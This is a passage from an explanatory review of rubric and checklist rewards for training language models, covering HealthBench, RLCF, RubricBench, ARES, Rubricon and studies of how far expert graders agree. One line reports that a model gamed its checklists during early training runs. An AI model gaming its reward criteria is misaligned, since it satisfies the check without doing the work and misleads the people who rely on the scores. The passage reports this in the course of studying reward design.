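In the final version of their paper, presented at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat plain overall scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. In the first version, they reported 28% and 13%. These are relative gains, so the 28% was a rise of seven percentage points. HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained to satisfy rubrics may have had an advantage there. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics, so it is the more independent test, but scores on it varied by 2 to 5 points in most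 of the experiments.

The generic rubric was no better than no rubric. Its four criteria are that the answer is free of errors, complete, concise and helpful, so the grader makes much the same overall judgment in four parts, with no new information. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with HealthBench's training questions, a generic rubric led to a score of 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for per-prompt rubrics. Including facts about the question in the criteria seems to matter more than writing the criteria down.

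Reference scoring supports this reading. It gives the grader the same facts without listing criteria, and in the first version's medical results it did almost as well as the best rubric method (31.6% against 31.9%). On those numbers, nearly all of the improvement came from the reference answer, not from splitting it into a list. The list helped more when the training questions came from HealthBench, where Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% for rubrics based on reference answers and 31.7% for reference scoring.

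Rubrics also made weak graders more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the grader, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The gap was smaller with GPT-4o mini as the grader (27.9% against 25.3%) and almost zero with a 14-billion-parameter grader. In a separate test, graders of several sizes rated about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and a deliberately worsened copy of each. They rated the original higher more often when they had a rubric.

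Implicit aggregation beat the weighted sum, which is the most awkward result for the idea of replacing holistic judgment. In the first version, the margin was two to six points, depending on the test and on who wrote the rubrics. Wolfe calls it small but consistent. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a grader balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do.

The gap could have other explanations. The weights were crude, and better ones might have closed it. The grader may also have noticed faults that were not on the list, since the researchers asked it to use the rubric to rate the answer's overall quality. In a further experiment with implicit aggregation, removing the importance labels from the rubrics did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), which suggests that the weights mattered little and that the list of things to look for was the useful part.

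The best version of this method therefore still relies on holistic judgment, but a language model makes that judgment, using expert notes. This makes the reward harder to adjust. With the weighted sum, a doctor who thinks the reward is too lenient about aspirin can raise the 0.8 weight and work out in advance which rankings will change. Implicit aggregation has no such weight. The doctor could stress the point in the rubric's wording, but would have to run the grader again to find out whether that had any effect. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit aggregation offers more transparency and control.

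### Checklists taken from the instruction

Reference answers are scarce outside fields like medicine and science. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* presents reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), a method that needs only the user's instruction. Its instructions come from WildChat.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to list an instruction's requirements, but this tends to produce a paraphrase of the instruction. The researchers found it better to start from failures. Four small models, the weakest with half a billion parameters, first answered the instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used these answers of mixed quality to write yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail. It also rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared 50 pairs of checklists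 by hand, they preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. They also judged the failure-based checklists more comprehensive, although GPT-4o rated the direct ones more comprehensive on a larger set. The trained model did better with failure-based checklists on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third.

The large model rates each answer from 0 to 100 on each question. Single ratings are erratic, so the researchers average 25 of them. Language models are poor at checks such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, so when a requirement is exact enough, the large model also writes a small program to test it. The program's score (0 or 100) is averaged with the model's rating. The overall score is again a weighted average.

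One instruction asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The model gave two answers, a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program passed both. The large model gave both 100 when asked for an overall rating with no checklist, but when it worked through the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0. The example shows why the researchers didn't rely on programs alone, and that even a capable grader can be too lenient when it isn't told what to check.

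RLCF uses these scores to build training data in advance rather than as a live reward. Before training begins, the model writes two answers to each instruction, and the researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. The answer with the higher overall score becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The data has the same form as human comparisons, but computation replaces the human labour. Grading took about four days on eight high-end processors, and the training itself took about three hours. After the model gamed its checklists in early runs, however, the researchers wrote one requirement by hand and added it to every list.

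The experiments compared RLCF with training that used two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, in place of checklists to pick the better answer in each pair. They also tested the large model as a grader without checklists. All the trained versions started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Who or what chose the better answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
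| (Starting model, no further training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Large model, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Large model with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a model meets, and FollowBench measures how often it meets all of them. The last two columns give win rates against GPT-4 on general requests, with AlpacaEval's adjusted for length. RLCF was the only method that improved on the starting model in all five tests. On the fifth, IFEval, both reward models led to slightly worse results than the starting model's.

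The second and last rows make the cleanest comparison because the same large model did the grading under almost the same prompt. Training on its grades made the model worse on all four tests when it graded without checklists, but better on all four when it used them. On FollowBench, the model trained with checklists scored five points higher than the one trained without them.

The paper's title claims more than the table supports. InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval all test whether a model follows stated requirements, which are what a checklist contains. Skywork did better than RLCF on general requests, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. RLCF's advantage also depended on the starting model. When the researchers began with a version of Qwen not yet trained to follow instructions, training it to imitate WildChat answers worked better on FollowBench than RLCF (55.8 against 51.7).

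A short instruction also provides little material for a checklist. One user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects the command of a fire crew. The first item on the resulting checklist repeats the question, and others check whether the text is concise, flows logically and avoids irrelevant information. These resemble the generic statements that did so badly in the medical experiments. For the parent's question about fever, such a checklist might check whether the answer explains what to do, but a grader would not learn from it that aspirin is dangerous.

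The researchers also tested how well each method predicts which of two answers is better on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The checklists did much worse. On safety questions, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and the researchers say that RLCF is not meant to replace safety training. Yet training with the checklists improved instruction following more. Agreement with existing labels is therefore a poor guide to how useful a reward will be in training, which makes it harder to judge written criteria by how closely they reproduce human verdicts.

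### What developers disclose

Both of these experiments used small models. The clearest account of rubric rewards in a leading commercial model is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It divides training tasks by how easy they are to check. For mathematics and code, simple rules or test cases supply the reward. For everything else, DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model. It uses what it calls rubric-guided data, and the model being trained also grades the answers. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading and its answers together.

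DeepSeek says that this gives better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its account of the method omits the number of annotations, any figures comparing the results with those of a conventional reward model, and who writes the rubrics. Using one model to write and grade answers removes the need to choose a separate grader, but a model with a mistaken belief about medicine may write the mistake and then approve it, unless the rubric happens to cover the point.

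Other companies, including Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2, have published less. The criteria that Shan and Shao list for GLM-5 include instruction following, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. OpenAI's researchers wrote the criteria for their rule-based rewards themselves, but a separate rubric for every prompt requires far too many criteria for a research team to write by hand.

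## Who writes the criteria, and can a model replace the human author?

A developer who wants a separate rubric for every prompt can hire experts to write them or have a language model do it. OpenAI hired physicians to write the rubrics for HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical chatbots. Researchers have since used those rubrics to train models and to judge rubrics written by models, so the way the physicians worked matters for these uses too.

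### How physicians wrote HealthBench

The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. They came from 26 specialties and, as the National Law Review reports, helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automated grading. Divided equally, the 48,562 criteria would come to about 185 per physician.

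Each criterion has a short description and a point value. The UK government's page about *HealthBench* gives an example from a conversation about insulin, where "Explains indication for insulin therapy" is worth 5 points. Points range from −10 to +10, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An answer's score is the sum of its points divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a physician gave the fever question 10 points for listing urgent signs, 5 for setting the dose by weight and −8 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that did all three would score 7 out of 15, or 47%.

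*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to assess Google's AI-written search summaries, breaks down the 41,180 criteria for 3,474 of the benchmark's conversations. Physicians wrote 85% of the criteria specifically for the conversation in which they appear. The rest come from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations. Three in ten of all the criteria describe content to avoid. Conversations have between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12. Some questions need more criteria than others, though part of that spread probably reflects how thorough each physician was.

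The most disputed part of a rubric is how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one item above another, so different rubrics may follow different personal standards. GAPS instead uses software to derive its rubrics from clinical guidelines, which replaces one doctor's opinion with that of the panel behind the guideline. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with physician-written criteria, weights every criterion equally but acknowledges that this doesn't reflect how serious different clinical errors are.

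Physicians also checked HealthBench's grading. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 model answers, so most answers got two opinions, and the two doctors sometimes disagreed. These verdicts covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so the check provides little evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, which are the great majority.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Two set the scope and principles, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked them against the medical evidence, and two settled disputes. The writers had to match their wording to the strength of the evidence, choosing between phrases such as "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of". They also merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim earned points twice.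 No one with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion could take part in the final ruling on it. These rules guard against wording errors and double counting, but they take a lot of expert time.

### Experts by the hour

Few developers publish how they obtain rubrics for training, and much of what outsiders know comes from journalists and job advertisements. In his 2026 report *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, the journalist Josh Dzieza writes that AI companies worried that chatbots trained on human ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. The companies have since paid professionals in other fields billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of, so that a model's work in those fields can be checked too.

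Many of these professionals work through Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dzieza follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who had lost work to ChatGPT. After an automated interview about her CV, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. On her first project, hundreds of people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell Katya its name or the project's purpose. They suspended the project two days after she started, and then cancelled it.

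That secrecy may affect the criteria as well as the workers. A good answer about a child's fever depends on whether the chatbot is for parents or nurses, and someone writing criteria without knowing the product has to guess which.

Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings with pay ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance specialists, and the company claimed an average of $86. One listing, *Rubric Creation Expert*, offered $40 to $45 an hour to write and assess rubrics for shopping tasks. In January 2026 Mercor said it paid about $2 million a day. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 contractors, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

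Knowledge of a field is apparently not enough to write good criteria. Mercor has advertised a "Rubric Academy", a paid 35-hour course that teaches experts to write prompts and matching rubrics before they can join its better-paid projects. Some projects also offer help during the work. In Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes typing rubrics into a shared database and queuing in a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. In about three months, the screenwriter was hired for seven projects and dismissed from all of them without warning. With that much turnover, the person who wrote a criterion may be gone when someone needs to know what it meant.

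Developers would like a model to write rubrics because experts are expensive. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rubrics for a medical dataset of 20,000 prompts. If an expert needed two hours per prompt at $86 an hour, the same work would cost roughly $3.4 million before any review.

### When a model's rubrics matched the doctors'

Gunjal and colleagues also directly compared physician-written rubrics with model-written ones. They held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and used about 3,500 of the others to train a small model. In one run, the training reward came from the physicians' rubrics. In the others, it came from rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote, with or without a reference answer, or from an overall score given without a rubric. The first and later versions of the paper report the same scores.

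| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall score, with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9 |

The model-written rubrics came out 1.1 points ahead of the physicians', a difference that could be due to chance. What appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another in the same paper. Gunjal and colleagues call the two kinds of rubric comparable.

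Even a tie is a good result for the model's rubrics, because the test favoured the physicians'. The same group of physicians also wrote the test criteria, and the 34 consensus criteria appear in both the training and the test conversations. A model trained on the physicians' rubrics was therefore trained on some of the criteria later used to score it.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because o3-mini's rubrics worked less well when it wrote them without reference answers. Their other results make this conclusion less clear. A model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, close to the score with physicians' rubrics. With rubrics from Qwen-7B, a far smaller model, the score was still 31.9%. In these experiments, having any question-specific rubric mattered more than who wrote it.

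One reason may be that these runs used implicit aggregation, which lets the grader consider faults the rubric doesn't list. That would hide some of the difference between a good rubric and a mediocre one. A strict weighted sum might have shown a clearer difference between the rubric authors.

Models seemed weakest at writing pitfalls, the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. Removing everything except the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that writing useful pitfalls requires foreseeing how a model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

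### When a model's rubrics fell far short

*RubricBench*, a benchmark from March 2026, suggests the opposite. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They asked language models to pick the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with a rubric written by people.

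For each human rubric, two annotators working separately each turned the user's instruction into a list of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. They did not see the two answers, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the answer they preferred. A senior reviewer merged the lists, kept the points on which they agreed, and removed anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The rubrics were then checked for contradictions and overlaps, and the team tested some of them on other model answers. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

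The table shows how often five of the models chose the answer that people had preferred.

| Model acting as grader | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the models' own rubrics, and by about 27 points for most models tested. Each comparison used the same grader for both sets of rubrics, so the difference comes from the criteria. More computation didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% accuracy even when it generated as many as 32 rubrics, but reached 75% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

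Two examples show what the model-written rubrics left out. One user asked for a program that would convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which cases it covered. The model's rubric treated the task as feasible and required particular software libraries, so it scored an answer higher for falsely claiming to handle everything. Another user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

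The second example is also a matter of taste. Some users would rather get an estimate at a clearly stated rate than be asked a question. The annotators decided that an answer should not guess, but a model given only the instruction could reasonably have decided otherwise.

The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics was widest on safety questions. Accuracy was between 25 and 39% with model-written rubrics, below the 50% expected from guessing, and around 90% with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to missing rules about when to refuse. But when to refuse is a policy decision, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards illustrate, and a rubric writer cannot tell from the user's message which policy applies.

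Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. The automatic methods recovered between 26 and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because the annotators listed only essential points, so even a sensible extra criterion counts as a hallucination. In a separate sample, the researchers gave their lowest rating for necessity to 18% of the model-written criteria and 10% of the human ones. On that evidence, the models' larger problem was leaving out about half or more of what the annotators thought essential.

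### Why the two results differ

The two experiments gave the models different material. In the best run by Gunjal and colleagues, the model had a reference answer that already contained an expert's view of what to include, and only had to turn it into a list of criteria, while in RubricBench it had only the instruction. If an expert had answered the question about savings by asking for the interest rate, a model could easily have turned that into a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues' run without reference answers is the fairer comparison with RubricBench, and in that run o3-mini trailed the physicians by almost three points.

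RubricBench is also hard by design. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs in which choosing the better answer depended on noticing subtle requirements or faulty reasoning. This explains how a grader without a rubric could score below 50%. During training, however, a model's answers to one prompt differ in many ordinary ways, and a mediocre rubric can rank many of them correctly.

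The experiments also define success differently. In RubricBench, a rubric succeeds when it leads the grader to the answer that one group of people preferred. The rubric it is compared with contains only points kept after a search for consensus. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether training improved a model, measured by the share of the doctors' points it earned. A rubric could do badly on the first measure and well on the second, as the RLCF checklists did. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of rubric, so the 27-point gap can't be read as a loss in training.

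Together, the results suggest that a model can write a usable rubric for an ordinary question, and a better one if it has an expert's answer to work from. Models are much less reliable when the right criteria depend on noticing that a request is impossible, incomplete or against a policy. Such requests are a minority in most collections, but mistakes on them can be serious.

### A million criteria from web documents

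Expert answers are expensive too, so some researchers have looked for reference material that already exists. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started with web pages and PDF files that developers use to teach language models to predict text. For each suitable document, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in a single step. To vary the questions, it wrote each one for a particular kind of reader, so one medical article might produce questions for a doctor, a student or a family carer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked that the question made sense without the document, that the answer was faithful to it, and that the rubric covered the main points. About 72% of the material passed these checks, leaving 101,847 questions with 1.1 million criteria, more than 20 times as many as in HealthBench.

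Li and colleagues trained the same small model on the same questions with four different rewards to see what the rubrics contributed. Their average score covers seven tests, including HealthBench and the instruction-following test IFEval.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Overall score, with reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
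| Same generic rubric for every question | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Separate rubric for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

The separate rubrics had the best average, mainly because of IFEval, but they came last on HealthBench, the one test in which physicians had written the criteria. Even an overall score with no rubric did better there. This reverses the order that Gunjal and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues used a weighted sum, which also did worse in the earlier work, but their generic rubric seems to have used one too, so the weighted sum can't be the whole explanation. The criteria may have been worse guides to what doctors value.

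One published rubric, about a herpes virus, suggests how that could happen. It gives 10 points for naming the virus and 8 for describing environmental triggers, and takes away 10 if the answer omits the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. Presumably the source document stressed that distinction. A physician might have given it much less weight, but the method has no step at which a physician could object.

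ARES therefore removes people from writing individual rubrics but still relies on the people who wrote the documents, including their mistakes and enthusiasms. Li and colleagues warn that the rubrics may carry over biases from the documents and the models that process them, and advise developers to keep some human oversight. The evaluation also depended on people. The poor result on HealthBench came to light only because doctors had written their own criteria.

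### Using experts' rubrics as the answer key

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues at the company Handshake AI, October 2026) describes a more elaborate method. It needs no human labels or rubrics, although it can use an expert's answer or notes where these exist. A language model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and the method tests them on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It assumes that the strong model will meet a good criterion more often. If four of five strong answers ask the child's age but only one of three weak answers does, that criterion's "edge" is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then looks for missing criteria and removes misleading ones.

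The edge saves a good deal of human work, but it depends on a human judgment about which model is better. It also can't show the value of a criterion that both models fail. If neither model asks the child's age, a criterion about asking has an edge of zero, although it might be the most important one on the list. The later steps can still add it if the model looking for gaps proposes it.

To test the finished rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues collected eight answers to each task and ranked them once with Rubricon's rubric and once with an expert's. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rubricon averaged 0.43 across four collections of expert rubrics, against 0.39 for the best rival method. Its score on HealthBench was 0.39. These figures are modest, but hard to interpret without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics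 would agree on the same eight answers. Most of the answers came from strong recent models, and even specialists might order them differently.

On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the answer that people preferred 59.8% of the time, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. This was the best result of the methods compared, but far below the roughly 85% that the strongest graders reached with human rubrics. GPT-5.1 wrote Rubricon's criteria, and a current model might do better, since the paper mentions GPT-6 as an example of a stronger model.

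Training a small model on Rubricon's rubrics raised its HealthBench score by 20.5%, to 4.5% above the score of the same model trained on the best rival's rubrics. The experiment did not include a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it shows that Rubricon improves on other automatic methods but not that it can replace doctors. Rubricon also used physicians' answers as examples when writing the rubrics.

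Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physicians' own answers did not score highly on the physicians' rubrics, so they stopped treating those answers as model answers. Doctors apparently ask for more in their criteria than they include in their replies. A rubric drawn from a doctor's answer may therefore set a different standard from one that a doctor writes from scratch, and neither standard is obviously right.

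Expert rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one collection because some of its criteria were vague and its demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. They used the remaining expert rubrics as the answer key, so any difference between Rubricon's ranking of answers and an expert's counted as Rubricon's error, even if the expert had overlooked something. This kind of test can show that a model has come close to the experts, but not that it has done better. For practical use, Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which they say takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

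## Do experts agree more once the criteria are written down?

An expert's rubric can serve as an answer key only if another expert would mark answers against it in much the same way. It is reasonable to expect that they would. Two doctors comparing answers to the question about fever might agree on the facts and still choose differently, because one cares more about a reassuring tone and the other about brevity. If they only have to decide whether an answer lists signs that call for urgent care, those preferences shouldn't matter.

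Research on how teachers mark students' work, summarised in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives some reasons to doubt that written criteria make experts agree more. A rater's overall impression can influence their judgments on separate criteria (the "halo effect"), experts recognise qualities they find hard to list in advance, and people are more reliable at comparing two things than at scoring one alone.

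### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of verdicts on which two people agree can be misleading. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, two graders who each tick "met" nine times out of ten without reading anything will agree 82% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works for scales with several steps too.

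Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in HealthBench, where physicians checked the automated grading by giving their own verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, so they agreed about 77.5% of the time. But 77% of all verdicts were "met", so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is therefore roughly 0.36, which is modest for doctors answering yes-or-no questions.

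### Where the HealthBench doctors split

Two doctors can disagree because one is stricter about everything. This is easy to correct, for example by adjusting the strict doctor's scores. Disagreement is much harder to correct when the doctors are equally strict overall but differ in how they judge individual answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to separate these possibilities using the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. In their statistical model, the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explains 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is unexplained. Strict doctors therefore accounted for very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

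The 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others. The choice of criterion explains much less of whether doctors disagree (between 3.6% and 6.9%, depending on the method). Doctors disagreed on every group of criteria, from 19% of cases for hedging to 30% for seeking more context, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not have solved the problem.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise, which includes doctors reacting differently to particular cases and random variation in each doctor's judgment from one occasion to the next. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual case. If one answer lists the emergency signs and another doesn't, the two should get different verdicts, and that difference is counted in the 81.8% even if the doctors agree about both answers.

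By a rough calculation, disagreement over the same answer makes up about 60% of the total variance in verdicts, including the 2.4% due to strictness. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two graders of the same case averages half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Real differences between answers make up a little over 20% of the total. About three quarters of the remainder is also disagreement.

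No doctor graded the same case twice, so it is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects settled differences of opinion. Some doctors might have graded a case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Unclear prompts stand out as a cause of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Doctors split in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where it involved no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, which makes the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times as high. Under a narrower label that covered only missing context, the odds were about 1.6 times as high.

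The parent who asks about a fever doesn't give the child's age, so one doctor may picture a six-year-old and another a newborn. They will then disagree about whether advice to wait a day is safe, however clearly the criterion is written. Doctors seem to agree fairly well on how an answer should handle unsettled medical evidence. But the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

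These results cover 34 criteria that had to be general enough to recur across conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the parts of these criteria, and the models labelled about 70% of the parts as value judgments rather than statements of fact or procedure. Doctors might agree more often on the more concrete criteria written for single conversations, but these results don't show whether they do.

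### Criteria written for one case

The Chinese medical test *ClinConsensus* comes closer to providing the missing data. It has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 (mostly residents) and one of 45 more senior doctors, graded the same answers from 11 models, producing 82,500 pairs of verdicts.

The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers, with a mean of 0.77. HealthBench's physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on the same measure, depending on the theme. Macro-F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, which would be about 50% here because the Chinese doctors marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met. A mean of 0.77 then corresponds to a kappa of around 0.54,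 well above HealthBench's 0.36.

That fits the idea that specific criteria are easier to agree on, but doesn't prove it. The figures combine case-specific criteria with shared ones, and both groups had checkers as well as graders, which may have made the verdicts more uniform.

Agreement was weakest on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of these models, more than a quarter of cases had a macro-F1 below 0.6, compared with about 6% for the three models with the best agreement. Many of the difficult answers were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. Telling the parent to "see a doctor if you are worried" would be an example. One doctor might accept this as a warning about urgent signs, while another might object that it names none.

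### Facts split well, other qualities less so

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, tested more directly how splitting a judgment affects agreement. They had six physicians rate answers to real patients' questions as a whole and one sentence at a time. The table shows agreement, measured with a version of kappa. The ranges reflect two ways of processing the sentence ratings.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
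|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Splitting answers into sentences improved agreement on correctness, because a doctor can check a medical fact without reading the rest of the answer. It greatly reduced agreement on relevance, which depends on how the sentences work together. Agreement on risks was low either way, and Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because the rater has to think of a warning that the answer left out.

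Splitting answers into sentences also seems to have reduced the influence of raters' taste. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by other doctors scored only 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, well behind the answers from language models. The doctors' answers scored 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Their answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had confused length with quality. Rating an answer sentence by sentence took nearly twice as long.

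This experiment divided the text being graded, not the grading standard, so it isn't a direct test of rubrics. A rubric lets the grader read the whole answer for each criterion, which should protect judgments such as relevance. But in other fields, too, graders agree more about facts than about broader qualities. In *VABench* (2026), a test of how AI systems carry out spatial tasks, three annotators were unanimous on 95.7% of verdicts on nine criteria about what the system had done, with a kappa of 0.94. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders' total scores for financial work had a correlation of 0.986. Their disagreements were rarely about numbers and mostly about whether someone else could check and maintain a spreadsheet model.

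Academic writing is harder to grade consistently. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors separately graded each of 55 research proposals by computer science students on 36 criteria. The instructors received written guidelines and training in how to apply them. Their average agreement was 0.79 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but only 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

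The two figures differ so much partly because most proposals got the same mark on many criteria. High agreement is then easy to reach by chance, and a few disagreements can bring alpha close to zero. For example, instructors agreed 83% of the time on the criteria for a proposal's metadata, yet alpha was 0.00. Zyska and colleagues consider the uncorrected figure more informative in such cases. By that measure, agreement was lowest on criteria about content, at 62% for methodology compared with 97% for form and structure. Alpha was not clearly lower for the content criteria than for the rest.

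In one of their examples, two instructors noticed that a proposal described broad goals but never stated a research question. One gave it 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0. The criterion had directed them to the same problem but didn't specify how many points to deduct for it.

### Checklists and overall marks in education

Teachers and medical examiners have argued for decades over whether to grade work by its parts or as a whole. Yang and colleagues report that both approaches can produce high agreement among graders. Individual studies don't show a consistent advantage for grading by parts.

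In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2024) had pairs of trained undergraduates score 1,006 essays by learners of English on ten traits, such as organisation and vocabulary, and then on overall quality. The raters agreed more on overall quality (an alpha of 0.76) than on any single trait (0.60 to 0.67). But they had scored the traits first, which may have helped them agree on overall quality. Agreement may also have been easier because errors on separate traits tend to cancel out in an overall score.

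Very detailed rubrics may make raters less consistent. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which raters showed halo effects, fatigue and inconsistency, especially when the rubric was fine-grained and they had many answers to mark.

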